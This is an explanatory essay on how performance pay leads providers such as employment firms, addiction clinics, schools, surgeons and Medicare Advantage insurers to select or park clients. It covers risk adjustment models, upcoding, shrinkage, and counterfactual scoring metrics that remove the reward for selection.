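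An invented example shows why a higher fee for the whole group may not be enough. A firm receives £6,000 for each person in a group who finds work, and proper help costs £1,000 per person. Help raises one client's chance of a job from 20% to 45%, which is worth £1,500 to the firm on average (25% of £6,000), so the firm pays for it. For another client in the same group, help raises the chance from 2% to 12%, which is worth only £600 on average. That is £400 less than the help costs, so the firm has a reason to park this client.

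If the government doubles the fee to £12,000, the firm can profit from helping both clients. But the government then pays an average of £2,700 more for the first client, whom the firm was already helping. Paying the higher fee only for the second client would be cheaper, but the government can do this only if it can tell the two apart. Graded fees therefore have the same weakness as risk adjustment, because a firm's staff may notice things in an interview that the government's categories leave out.

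### Addiction treatment in Maine

In the early 1990s, Maine introduced performance-based contracts for nonprofit addiction clinics. Shen (2003) examined whether the clinics responded by treating less severely addicted people. The contracts applied to clients whose treatment the state's Office of Substance Abuse paid for. Shen compared these clients with other outpatients, whose treatment was paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

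After the contracts began, the share of state-funded outpatients in the most severe category fell by 7 percent, while the share among Medicaid outpatients rose by 2 percent. The difference remained after Shen controlled for other factors. Because the share rose among Medicaid outpatients, a general decline in severe addiction in Maine is unlikely to explain the result.

But a severely addicted person who leaves outpatient care may have moved to more suitable treatment. Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance-based contracting*, also studied Maine and found that the contracts led to more referrals and matched the intensity of treatment more closely to how ill people were. They estimated that dumping increased too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

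The two papers are compatible, because a clinic that refers clients with the most severe problems to a residential programme is left with outpatients whose problems are less severe on average, even though nobody has lost treatment. Shen's figures cover outpatient programmes, so they can't show how many people moved to better care and how many went without treatment.

### Schools that chose who took the test

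Most state schools cannot refuse a weak pupil, but they may be able to keep that pupil's score out of their results. During most of the 1990s, Texas rated its schools mainly on pass rates, and it did not count the scores of pupils in special education until 1999. If 70 of a school's 100 pupils would pass, the school could raise its pass rate from 70% to 78% (70 out of 90) by moving ten of the other 30 into special education, even if no pupil learned more.

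The study *Accountability Texas-style* found that primary schools in Texas disproportionately left low achievers out of the official test. Some pupils received special-education or language exemptions, and others had missing scores. The schools' gains on the official test did not appear on the Stanford Achievement Test, which had no consequences for the schools.

Besides leaving out weak pupils, schools may have created this gap by drilling pupils in the format of the official test, which would have helped them less on a different one. Some of the exempted pupils no doubt did need special education. The pattern is common, however. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* notes that scores on tests with high stakes for schools often improve dramatically, while scores on low-stakes tests of similar content improve slightly or not at all.

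A pupil exempted from testing may still receive a good education, but Texas secondary schools had more damaging ways to remove pupils from their results. Education Next cites studies which found that some schools made low achievers repeat ninth grade (at about age 14) and that some even encouraged them to drop out. *Accountability Texas-style* found sharp increases in the number of ninth-graders who repeated the year or disappeared from school, and concluded that these practices had reduced opportunities for African American and Latino pupils.

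### Attention to pupils near the pass mark

A pass rate also affects which pupils teachers help. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and extra lessons would raise any pupil's score by ten points. A pupil who would have scored 30 still fails, and one who would have scored 90 passes anyway. Only the pupil who would have scored 55 changes the school's pass rate, so the school has reason to give the lessons to that pupil, even though all three would learn the same amount.

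Koning and Heinrich treat schools' neglect of some pupils as a form of parking and describe two studies of it. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) concluded that Chicago schools' focus on a pass mark had left out pupils far below and far above it. Figlio and Rouse (2006) found that Florida schools under pressure to get more pupils over a minimum standard concentrated on lower-scoring pupils at the expense of high achievers, and on the subjects and year groups that the state tested.

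The two results differ for the weakest pupils. A low pass mark leads schools to focus on weak pupils, as in Florida, which may be reasonable if the government most wants to help them. With a higher pass mark, the weakest pupils may be too far below it to be worth a school's effort. By choosing the pass mark, the government therefore decides, perhaps unintentionally, which pupils schools have most reason to neglect.

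Thresholds for whole organisations cause a related problem. American training centres received a bonus for meeting a target, and they had some control over when a trainee officially left the programme and entered the statistics. Koning and Heinrich report that Courty and Marschke found centres delayed the exits of trainees who were doing poorly in bad years. In good years, centres that were confident of meeting their target let more of these trainees leave, since a few extra failures would not cost them the bonus. The timing made no difference to the trainees' prospects. The Dutch contracts paid a fee for each placement and had no threshold, so firms had less to gain from timing exits.

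### Bonuses for doctors in New Jersey

In 2009, twelve New Jersey hospitals began paying doctors bonuses for reducing the cost of treating admitted Medicare patients. The bonus depended on how the cost of treating a patient compared with earlier costs for patients in the same category of diagnosis and severity. The largest possible bonus averaged $444 for a patient who did not need surgery and $702 for one who did. Doctors paid no penalty if costs rose.

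In *How Do Doctors Respond to Incentives?*, Alexander (2020) pointed out that doctors could earn more without changing anyone's treatment by sending the healthier patients in each category to a hospital that paid the bonus. Doctors decide which patients to admit and, except in emergencies, often where to send them. The average doctor in the study worked at more than two hospitals, and 37% of doctors had worked both in hospitals that joined the scheme and in hospitals that never did.

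Alexander analysed about 1.7 million hospital stays between 2006 and 2013, mainly comparing the patients a doctor admitted to participating hospitals with those the same doctor admitted elsewhere, before and after the bonuses began. To measure patients' health, Alexander used the Charlson index, which gives points for serious conditions such as heart failure, diabetes and cancer. The points came from patients' earlier hospital visits, so a doctor could not change them by recording the current illness differently.

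Among patients who did not need surgery, the average index at participating hospitals fell by 0.09 from a typical level of 2.67, or about 3.5%. Part of the change came from decisions about whom to admit, since it also appeared among emergency patients, whom doctors could not redirect to another hospital. Doctors also seem to have changed where they sent people, because the mix of patients became healthier even when Alexander looked only at non-emergency cases with diagnoses that nearly always lead to admission, though that estimate is less precise.

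There was no clear change among surgical patients. Most surgical diagnoses lead to admission anyway, and Alexander suggests that these patients are more alike, which makes it harder to pick out those who will cost less to treat. Doctors also did not exaggerate how ill their patients were. Software assigned the severity category, and the hospital that paid the bonus was well placed to notice false records.

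Sending a patient to a different hospital may do little harm. Admitting someone who would otherwise have gone home is worse, since a hospital stay takes up the patient's time, costs them money and puts them at risk of infection. If beds are scarce, a sicker patient may also be left without one. After accounting for patients' health, Alexander found no offsetting reduction in costs, length of stay or the use of scans under the scheme.

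An early official evaluation had reported savings of 8% per admission, and the scheme grew to 23 hospitals in 2013. Alexander found a similar apparent saving, $420 per patient, by comparing participating hospitals before and after the bonuses began. When the analysis also included other New Jersey hospitals and adjusted for patients' recorded health, costs appeared to have risen by about $600, though this was not statistically different from zero. Adjusting for health made little difference on its own, but the saving disappeared when Alexander added the comparison hospitals.

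### What makes selection larger or smaller?

Whether providers can refuse people affects how they select. Koning and Heinrich note that employment firms in Britain and Australia cannot send assigned clients back but can still park them, which means giving them little help. Schools are in a similar position. Requiring providers to accept everyone therefore does little for the hardest cases unless somebody also checks what help those people receive.

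It also matters how directly the reward reaches the people who make the decisions. The Corpus Christi caseworkers did not receive their centre's bonus. By contrast, the centre in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, passed the pressure on to the organisations it hired. Heinrich found that it awarded contracts mainly on past cost per job placement and set contractors tougher targets than the state had set for the centre. Heckman and colleagues report that caseworkers there knew the targets well and strongly emphasised low-cost placements. Heinrich's findings don't measure how many people the contractors turned away, but they show why a study of one centre can't represent the other 600.

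Addiction clinics, like surgeons without a waiting list, also have less reason to refuse difficult patients if empty places cost them money. In 2002, Delaware introduced incentives for clinics to use more of their capacity, keep patients active in treatment and get them to complete it. *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, a review of payment schemes, reports that the clinics filled more of their places and more patients met the participation targets, while patients appeared to be getting more severely ill.

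Other research on addiction treatment has found no selection. *Incentives in a public addiction treatment system* (2018) compared programmes with and without incentive contracts, and found that clients became more severely addicted over time in both groups, with no difference between them. A wider review, *Drug treatment service procurement*, also concluded that financial incentives had not led providers to select the wrong clients. These results make Shen's finding look less typical, although studies that rely on recorded severity could miss a clinic that turned people away for unrecorded reasons.

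The same review found that incentives had little or no effect on whether people stayed in treatment or completed it, and that payment by results had not improved recovery. Some of these payments may have been too weak to change whom clinics accepted or how they treated patients. If so, stronger incentives could still lead to selection even though these did not. The Dutch contracts for unemployed people are more encouraging, because the incentive was strong enough to raise the number of people in work, yet firms did not send more clients back.

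## How well does risk adjustment work?

Risk adjustment removes the reward for turning away hard cases only if the model's predictions are accurate for the patients a provider might refuse. Researchers test how well a model ranks patients by risk (discrimination) and whether its predicted risks match actual death rates (calibration). The main heart surgery models rank patients fairly well, but their predictions are often wrong for emergencies and for the sickest patients.

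### Ranking patients and predicting their risk

The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic, also known as the area under the curve. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

The two dominant models for predicting death after adult cardiac surgery are the STS model, from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, an American professional body, and EuroSCORE II, which surgeons in Europe have used since 2012. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of mortality risk prediction models in adult cardiac surgery*, Sinha, Dimagli and colleagues (2021) pooled 41 studies and found average c-statistics of 0.76 for the STS model and 0.78 for EuroSCORE II, a difference too small to call either one better. Models fitted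 to a single place can do a little better. California's health data agency, HCAI, reports 0.84 in its draft *Logistic Regression Risk Model for Isolated CABG Operative Mortality, 2024*, based on 12,949 bypass patients.

Even a model with a good c-statistic leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual patients. Sinha, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, analysed 227,087 operations in the UK. Under EuroSCORE II, the patients who died had an average predicted risk of death of only 12%, compared with 3% for the survivors. Planned operations, the safest kind, accounted for 39% of the deaths.

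A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated, because halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) bypass model, which dates from 2018, currently predicts too few deaths. In the STS's *Adult Cardiac Surgery Database Quality Improvement Series Webinar* (2026), the speaker put the latest national ratio of actual to predicted deaths at 1.23. The correction factors published by the STS imply similar ratios for earlier years, 1.29 for 2023 and 1.24 for 2024. This is unusual, because older models tend to predict too many deaths as surgery gets safer.

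The society deals with the problem by recalibrating its model each time it reports, so that predicted deaths nationwide equal actual deaths. In the webinar's example, a hospital with two deaths against 3.2 predicted has a ratio of 0.63 on the original model and 0.51 after recalibration. A ratio of 1 therefore means average for the current period, not a fixed standard of safety.

A model can predict the national total correctly and still be wrong for some kinds of patient. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a model's predictions can be too extreme, meaning too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest, or too modest, meaning the reverse. Surgeons have a reason to accept the sickest patients when predictions are too extreme and to refuse them when predictions are too modest.

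### Emergencies and very high-risk patients

The table shows how EuroSCORE II performed in groups that surgeons might want to seek out or avoid. The first three rows come from studies in the 2021 review by Sinha and colleagues, the fourth from *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery*, and the last from *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, a study of one Latin American hospital.

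| Patients | c-statistic | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Planned surgery, three Italian centres | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Urgent and emergency surgery, same centres | 0.82 | 1.3 |
| High-risk patients, the Netherlands and Birmingham | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| Repeat heart surgery | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| Predicted risk of 10% or more, Latin American hospital | – | 1.96 |

In Italy, the model ranked patients' risk well within both groups, but it predicted too many deaths after planned surgery and too few after urgent and emergency surgery. A surgeon could have looked much better than average by doing only planned operations. Multiplying every prediction by the same number would not have fixed this, because the ratio of actual to predicted deaths would still have been almost twice as high for urgent and emergency patients as for planned ones.

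In the Dutch and British study, the total number of deaths was close to the prediction, but the c-statistic was only 0.67. Some of that drop is inevitable when a study includes only high-risk patients, because their predicted risks are more alike. Even so, the model gives limited help in telling more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones in the group where surgeons have most reason to be selective.

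The Latin American figure comes from 61 patients at one hospital, and 20 of them died. The model also predicted too few deaths among that hospital's low-risk patients, so the hospital's care may have been worse than average, or its patients may have been sicker in ways the model omits, but a ratio from one hospital can't distinguish between these explanations.

National registers are more informative, though their results differ. In *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting*, Roefs, Sartipy and colleagues (2026) re-estimated the model on 45,016 Dutch operations and tested the result on 16,374 Swedish ones. According to CTSNet's summary, the original model tended to predict too little risk for high-risk patients. But in the UK, Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that EuroSCORE II predicted too much risk at every level. The same model could therefore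 discourage surgeons from accepting very sick patients in one country and reward them for accepting such patients in another.

Refitting the model to local data is an easy way to correct its predicted risks. The Dutch and Swedish version ranked patients about as well as the original, with a c-statistic of 0.80, but its predicted risks were closer to the actual death rates. The researchers left out emergencies, so this version doesn't cover them.

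### Risks that are missing from the records

A model can be well calibrated and still reward selection. In the earlier example of 100 patients, 80 had a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 had a 15% risk. Now suppose that ten of those 20 are frail, with a true risk of 25%, and ten are robust, with a true risk of 5%. The surgeon can see the difference, but it isn't in the records, so the model predicts 15% for all 20.

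| | Operates on all 100 | Declines the ten frail patients | Declines the ten robust patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Average actual deaths | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.43 |

Skill is the same in all three columns, but a surgeon who declines the frail patients looks 43% better than average, and one who declines the robust patients looks 43% worse.

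The usual tests would not reveal the problem. The model in this example has a c-statistic of 0.81, about the same as real models, and its predictions are correct on average for both risk groups. Recording frailty would remove all of the surgeon's false advantage but raise the c-statistic only to 0.83. The change is small because the c-statistic covers all patients, most of whom are low-risk, while selection need involve only a few.

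Refitting the model could make things worse. If every surgeon declined frail patients, only 5% of the high-risk patients who had surgery would die, and a model refitted to those records would predict 5% for all high-risk patients. A surgeon who still operated on all 100 patients would then have 3.8 deaths against 1.8 expected, a ratio of 2.1. Real surgeons don't all behave alike, so the effect would be smaller, but when selection is widespread, refitting does tend to make it harder to detect.

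*Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* (Iacobescu, Lunguleac and colleagues, 2026) lists the omission of frailty among the main criticisms of EuroSCORE II, which records poor mobility but not frailty more generally. It also mentions the omission of liver disease, which roughly triples the odds of death in California's draft model. A surgeon scored with a model that omits liver disease would have a reason to avoid patients who have it.

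The same review counters that even experienced surgeons have limited ability to predict outcomes. If so, they may often turn away the wrong people and gain little. But to gain from selection, a surgeon only needs to notice a risk factor that the model omits, not predict better than the model does. In the example, a surgeon who didn't know the patients' exact risks would still do very well by avoiding anyone who looked frail.

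### Does machine learning help?

Logistic regression, the standard method, adds up the effects of separate risk factors. Machine-learning models can also account for complicated combinations of them. In 2023, Sinha and colleagues compared the two approaches using the 18 characteristics in EuroSCORE II. They fitted the models to operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on those from 2017 to early 2019.

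| | c-statistic | Average calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE II | 0.818 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression, refitted to UK data | 0.822 | 0.23 |
| Neural network | 0.820 | 0.19 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.834 | 0.39 |

XGBoost was best at ranking patients by risk, but the researchers judged the clinical benefit modest. Most of the improvement in calibration came from using recent British data, since the refitted logistic regression had less than half the calibration error of EuroSCORE II and was better calibrated than XGBoost. The models' accuracy varied markedly between hospitals, but within any one hospital it differed little from model to model. The variation between hospitals could reflect differences in patients that none of the 18 characteristics captured, or differences in the quality of care.

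Iacobescu and colleagues consider machine learning the largest advance in the field, but they add that the new models still need testing on outside groups of patients. Even a much better algorithm could not detect frailty from records that contain no trace of it, so adding new measurements may improve risk adjustment more than changing the method. In one study in their review, adding blood tests for inflammation and heart strain raised the STS model's c-statistic from 0.66 to 0.74. The starting value was unusually low, so other hospitals may see less benefit.

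### How much of a surgeon's score is luck?

About 2% of American bypass patients died in 2025, according to the Society of Thoracic Surgeons. A surgeon who does 150 operations at that risk should expect three deaths. One more death raises the rate from 2.0% to 2.7%, and one fewer lowers it to 1.3%.

Swings of this size are common. An exactly average surgeon, with three expected deaths, has about an 8% chance of six or more, which would at least double the published rate, and a 5% chance of none. A surgeon whose true death rate is twice the average has about a 15% chance of three or fewer deaths, and so of looking average or better.

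Pooling several years, as New York does, reduces the noise. Another method is shrinkage, which moves each surgeon's figure towards the average, and moves it furthest when the surgeon has done few operations. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*estimate* = *w* × surgeon's own rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate

The weight *w*, which lies between 0 and 1, equals *V* / (*V* + *C*), where *V* is the variance of surgeons' true death rates and *C* is the variance that chance adds to this surgeon's observed rate. More operations make *C* smaller, so the surgeon's own record counts for more. The table assumes an average rate of 2% and true rates that typically differ from it by 0.7 percentage points.

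| | One year, 150 operations | Three years, 450 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 3 | 9 |
| Change in the raw rate from one extra death, in percentage points | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Typical chance variation in the raw rate, in percentage points | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Weight on the surgeon's own record | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Estimate for a surgeon with a raw rate of 4% | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) uses a more elaborate version of this method to report an odds ratio for each hospital alongside the observed-to-expected ratio. In an example from the STS webinar, a hospital with three deaths in 50 bypass operations has an observed-to-expected ratio of 7, but its odds ratio would be far lower. A hospital with no deaths in 50 operations doesn't get a perfect score, because it would probably have had a death if it had done more operations.

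Shrinkage should make surgeons less afraid to operate on sick patients. In the one-year column, an extra death adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, compared with 0.67 to the raw rate. But shrinkage also makes a dangerous surgeon who does few operations look nearly average. Pooling years has a drawback too, because a surgeon who improved this year is still judged partly on deaths from two years ago.

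Neither method corrects for unrecorded risk. The surgeon who declines frail patients has a lower ratio every year, so this false advantage will look more convincing as the state pools more years of data.

### Recording patients as sicker than they are

A provider can also improve an adjusted score by raising the number of expected deaths. In a 1995 study of New York's system in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found that the recorded frequency of several risk factors, including chronic lung disease, had risen steeply soon after the programme began. They argued that changes in recording explained a substantial part of the fall in risk-adjusted deaths.

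In Hannan's figures for 1989 to 1992, the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41% and the raw rate by 21%. The 41% fall is the fair measure of progress if patients really became as much sicker as the records suggest, but the 21% fall is closer if only the recording changed. Some of the change in recording may have been honest, since hospitals new to the system had probably missed some conditions at first, and adding them would make the records more accurate.

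In California's draft model, labelling an operation urgent instead of elective multiplies the predicted odds of death by 1.73, which turns a 2% risk into 3.4%. A surgeon with 150 elective patients at 2% risk who relabelled 30 of them as urgent would raise the expected deaths from 3.0 to 3.4. With three actual deaths, the ratio of actual to expected deaths would fall from 1.00 to 0.88. What counts as urgent is partly a matter of judgement, so an auditor might struggle to prove that any one label was wrong.

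If many surgeons labelled non-urgent patients as urgent, the urgent group would become healthier on average, and the risk model would give the label less weight when it was next refitted. Surgeons who used the label honestly would then get too little credit for operating on urgent patients.

The rules for missing data also affect what hospitals record. McAllister and colleagues, who built the British angioplasty model, treated any risk factor a hospital had not recorded as absent. A hospital with incomplete records therefore gets a lower expected death rate and a worse score. This gives hospitals a reason to complete the forms, but not to complete them accurately. Software rejected impossible values, but nobody independently checked the entries.

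### Medicare Advantage

The largest test of risk adjustment is Medicare Advantage, which uses it to set payments rather than to compare death rates. The programme lets Americans on Medicare get their cover from a private insurer, which receives a fixed monthly payment for each member. In 2023 it had 31.6 million members and cost about $455 billion, excluding drugs, according to *Two Paths for Medicare's Future*, Albanese's briefing for the Paragon Health Institute think tank.

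The government multiplies an insurer's base payment by each member's risk score, which averages 1.0 and depends on age, sex and recorded diagnoses. If the base payment is $12,000 a year, a diagnosis that adds 0.2 to the score raises the payment by $2,400. Without this adjustment, insurers would profit from healthy members and lose money on sick ones.

In 2004, Medicare began basing its payments to insurers on a much fuller set of diagnoses. Jason Brown, Mark Duggan and colleagues reported in 2014 that insurers then enrolled people with higher risk scores than before, as the government had intended. But these people cost less than others with the same scores, and the researchers found no evidence that overpayments had fallen overall.

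They attributed this to the way medical costs vary. Healthy people cost roughly the same, while people with a serious diagnosis may cost very little or a great deal. In an invented example, the formula pays $4,000 for each healthy person, whose actual costs range from $3,000 to $5,000. It pays $15,000 for each person with diabetes and heart disease, whose costs range from $8,000 to $22,000. An insurer can gain at most $1,000 by picking the right healthy person, but up to $7,000 by picking the right person from the sicker group. Better adjustment made sick people worth enrolling, which gave insurers a reason to look for the cheaper ones among them.

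Favourable selection can occur without an insurer refusing anyone. Albanese suggests that members' preferences are a likely cause, since people who accept a limited choice of doctors in return for lower charges may need less care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that favourable selection raised payments by roughly 9% in 2024, even after risk adjustment.

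Upcoding adds to the cost. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton compared areas where Medicare Advantage was growing at different speeds. An area's average risk score rose as people switched from the traditional programme to private insurers, even though switching doesn't change the average health of the area's population. In their 2020 paper, they estimated that members' scores were 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The gap was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated.

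Part of this gap arises because doctors in the traditional programme are paid mostly per service and so have little reason to record every diagnosis. Albanese cites research that attributes about 22% of the gap to this. Private insurers' records may therefore be more accurate in some cases, but the government still pays more for the same patient.

To offset inflated scores, Medicare cuts all Medicare Advantage scores by 5.9%, the legal minimum, which it has never exceeded. This makes payment about right for an insurer that inflates its scores by 6% (1.06 × 0.941 = 0.997). An insurer that inflates them by 16% is still overpaid by about 9%, and one that doesn't inflate them at all is underpaid by 5.9%. The cut also barely reduces the reward for adding another diagnosis.

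Software that drafts a doctor's notes or searches old records for unlisted conditions could strengthen this incentive by making extra diagnoses easier to find. It could also improve risk adjustment, if the conditions are real and the doctor had not recorded them. One way to test whether the added diagnoses are real is to compare these patients' later costs and death rates with those of other patients who have the same diagnosis.

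The effect on a report card would depend on how many hospitals had the software. If one hospital's tool raised its expected deaths by 10%, its ratio of actual to expected deaths would fall from 1.00 to 0.91 without any change in care. Recalibration would cancel this gain if expected deaths rose by 10% at every hospital. When private insurers record more than the traditional programme does, Medicare's only protections are the uniform cut and audits of insurers' records.

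### What adjustment achieves, and why more variables may not help

Risk adjustment is imperfect but much fairer than publishing raw death rates, even in the Italian data, where the model fitted badly. Suppose one surgeon does only planned operations and has the Italian centres' death rate for them, 1.7%, while an equally good surgeon does only urgent and emergency operations and has a death rate of 8.1%. On raw figures, the second surgeon looks almost five times as dangerous. After adjustment, their ratios are 0.68 and 1.3, so the second looks about twice as dangerous. The comparison is still unfair, but surgeons gain far less by avoiding emergencies.

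Even when predictions are accurate, two hospitals may not be comparable. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons warns against comparing hospitals' ratios of actual to expected deaths unless the hospitals treat similar patients. A hospital with a ratio of 0.8 for planned surgery and 1.4 for emergencies, and equal numbers of expected deaths in each, would have an overall ratio of 1.1. It could lower that to 0.8 by giving up emergencies.

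Adding variables can improve a risk model, but some variables reflect the provider's own mistakes. In the study of repeat heart surgery, patients who had more procedures in one operation spent longer on the heart-lung machine and died more often. A long time on the machine may reflect a difficult case or a slow surgeon. If a complication raises a patient's risk of death from 2% to 20% and the model adjusts for it, the surgeon who caused the complication is judged against an expected risk ten times as high. For this reason, the STS adjusts only for factors present before surgery, and McAllister and colleagues left out anything that happened during or after an angioplasty.

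Some useful variables are also hard to collect. Half of the British angioplasty records, and two thirds of those for the most urgent cases, had no measurement of how well the heart was pumping. When McAllister and colleagues added this measurement to their model, the c-statistic rose only from 0.848 to 0.852. They left it out, partly because it can change quickly during an emergency. As the frailty example shows, such a small rise doesn't prove that a variable is useless to a surgeon choosing patients. But adjusting for a measurement that is missing for most emergencies can't do much to protect the surgeons who accept them.

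The rule of using only earlier information can still fail when the score is for a whole hospital. California's draft adjusts for pneumonia and for an angioplasty in the six hours before surgery. Of the 76 patients who had such an angioplasty, eight died. Some of the 76 may have needed surgery because an angioplasty at the same hospital had gone wrong. For those patients, the adjustment protects the surgeon from unfair blame but also excuses the hospital.

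## Which measures would stop rewarding selection?

Better risk models make death rates fairer, but a death rate is still an average over the patients a surgeon chose to accept. Wang, Bates and colleagues (*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, 2023) looked for a score that a surgeon could maximise only by doing as much good as possible. In their solution, a regulator compares each patient's outcome with what would have happened without treatment, then adds up the improvements instead of averaging them.

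### A provider who wants a high score

In the model, a regulator announces how it will calculate the score, and a provider then treats whichever patients give the highest expected score. The regulator knows some characteristics *x* of each patient, such as age and diagnosis. Patients with characteristics *x* have an average outcome of μ₁(*x*) with treatment and μ₀(*x*) without it. The difference, τ(*x*) = μ₁(*x*) − μ₀(*x*), is the treatment effect.

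Welfare, *V*, is the average benefit across all the patients the provider could have treated:

*V* = average of *T* × τ(*x*)

Here *T* is 1 if the provider treats the patient and 0 if it doesn't. Regret is the highest *V* the provider could have achieved minus the *V* it achieved. Regret is zero if a score leads the provider to do the most good it can.

In the earlier example of 100 patients, let the outcome be 1 if a patient survives and 0 if not. The treatment effect is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20 for each of the 20 high-risk patients and 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01 for each of the 80 low-risk ones. Operating on everyone saves 4.8 lives. A surgeon who operates only on the low-risk patients saves 0.8, so the regret for the whole group is 4.0 lives.

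The provider in the model knows all these averages, has no costs and cares only about the expected score. The model can therefore show which patients a score favours, but not how many real surgeons would select patients to improve their score.

### Averages and totals

Wang and colleagues compare three scores. In the formulas, Σ means adding up over all patients, and *Y* is the outcome that actually occurred.

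| Score | Formula | Whom the provider treats |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome of the treated | Σ*TY* ÷ Σ*T* | Only the group with the highest μ₁ |
| Average improvement over the untreated outcome | Σ*T*(*Y* − μ₀) ÷ Σ*T* | Only the group with the highest τ |
| Total treatment effect | Σ*T*(*Y* − μ₀) | Everyone with a positive τ |

A provider who treats nobody scores zero, so in each case it treats a group only if doing so brings a score above zero.

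Each of the first two scores is a weighted average over the groups the provider treats. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so adding any group other than the best one lowers the score. With the total, each patient adds τ(*x*) on average, so the expected score for *n* patients is *n* × *V*. A provider who maximises the score also maximises welfare, and regret is zero, even if capacity is limited. With only 20 operating slots, the surgeon in the example would give them to the high-risk patients, saving 4.0 lives instead of 0.2.

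The table applies the scores to the 100 patients.

| | Operates on all 100 | Only the 80 low-risk | Only the 20 high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average survival of the treated | 96.2% | **99.0%** | 85.0% |
| Average improvement, in percentage points | 4.8 | 1.0 | **20.0** |
| Total lives saved | **4.8** | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Regret, in lives | 0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Scoring surgeons on their average improvement stops rewarding them for avoiding hard cases but starts rewarding them for avoiding easy ones. The 80 low-risk operations save 0.8 lives, yet they lower the surgeon's average from 20.0 points to 4.8.

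Average survival can also reward operations that do harm. Suppose only 0.5% of the low-risk patients would die without surgery. Operating on all 80 would then cause 0.4 more deaths than not operating, but these patients would still give the surgeon the best survival rate. The regret would be 4.4 lives, which is more than the 4.0 that the best decisions could save. Wang and colleagues prove that this regret has no upper limit if untreated outcomes have no upper limit. Survival does have a limit, since a surgeon can lose at most one life per patient. If the measure is average improvement instead, regret can't exceed the most good the provider could have done, because the provider never treats a group that treatment harms.

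A regulator can't solve the problem with any formula that uses only treated patients' outcomes. Imagine two towns where patients do equally well after surgery, but without it they would have died in one town and recovered anyway in the other. Such a formula gives surgeons the same incentives in both towns, so those incentives must be wrong in one of them.

Counting survivors removes the reward for being selective, but it gives credit for operating on people who don't need surgery.

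Wang and colleagues used two sets of medical records to estimate how much the choice of score could matter. One covered horses with colic, some of which had surgery. The other covered 7,264 stroke patients in a trial that compared aspirin plus heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, with aspirin alone. The stroke outcome combined death, recovery and side effects into a single number of points. The researchers fitted a statistical model to estimate each outcome with and without treatment, assumed the estimates were correct, and worked out whom a provider would treat under each score.

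| Score | Horses treated | Extra survivors per 100 horses | Stroke patients given heparin | Change in outcome points per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome of the treated | 19% | 0.0 | 0.01% | +0.004 |
| Average improvement | 0.4% | 0.4 | 0.01% | +0.01 |
| Total outcome of the treated | 67% | 4.3 | 67% | −8.3 |
| Total treatment effect | 24% | 7.4 | 19% | +2.5 |

Rewarding average outcomes leads to far too few treatments. A provider maximising average improvement would operate on only one horse, the one with the most to gain. Rewarding total outcomes, without subtracting the outcomes expected without treatment, works fairly well for the horses but would harm the stroke patients, because the model estimated that most of them were better off without heparin. These results are calculated for a hypothetical provider, and the researchers say they can't verify the estimated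 effects for the horses.

### Better than whom?

For deaths, the total treatment effect is the number expected without surgery minus the number that occurred. In the example, that is 8.6 − 3.8 = 4.8. Ordinary risk adjustment instead compares actual deaths with the number expected with an average surgeon. An average surgeon therefore has an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.00 after operating on all 100 patients, only the 80 or only the 20, even though this saves 4.8, 0.8 or 4.0 lives respectively. Accurate adjustment removes the penalty for accepting a hard case but adds no reward for doing so.

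The penalty remains for a surgeon who is worse than average. Suppose 20% of the high-risk patients die when this surgeon operates, compared with 15% when an average surgeon does and 35% without surgery. Accepting all 20 of these patients saves three lives but raises the surgeon's ratio from 1.00 to 1.26.

Whether the weaker surgeon should accept these patients depends on who else would operate on them. If an average surgeon has room, the patients are better off going there, yet the total treatment effect gives the weaker surgeon 15 points of credit for each patient accepted, even though that patient's risk of death is 5 points higher than it would be with the average surgeon. The formula is right only if μ₀ describes what would happen to a patient this surgeon declined. If 60% of such patients would find an average surgeon and the rest would have no operation, the right baseline is 23% (0.6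 × 15% + 0.4 × 35%), and the weaker surgeon slightly lowers the patients' average risk of death by accepting them. To set that baseline, a regulator would have to follow patients after a surgeon declines them.

Cautious surgeons also fare better under the total. In the example, a surgeon who operates only on the low-risk patients has about a 19% chance of a score below zero, since two deaths are enough to cause one. A surgeon who operates on everyone has about a 1% chance, since it would take nine deaths.

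### Ranking hospitals of different sizes

Total lives saved is a poor measure for ranking hospitals. A hospital with 1,000 patients like those in the example saves 48 lives, and one with 100 saves 4.8, even though the two are equally good. A hospital with more high-risk patients also scores higher than an equally skilled one with fewer, because it has more lives to save.

Wang and colleagues show that a regulator can multiply each patient's contribution by any positive weight that depends on *x* without changing whom a provider wants to treat. A positive weight can't turn a benefit into a harm. The regulator can therefore weight every hospital's patients to match one reference population and divide by the number of patients the hospital could have treated.

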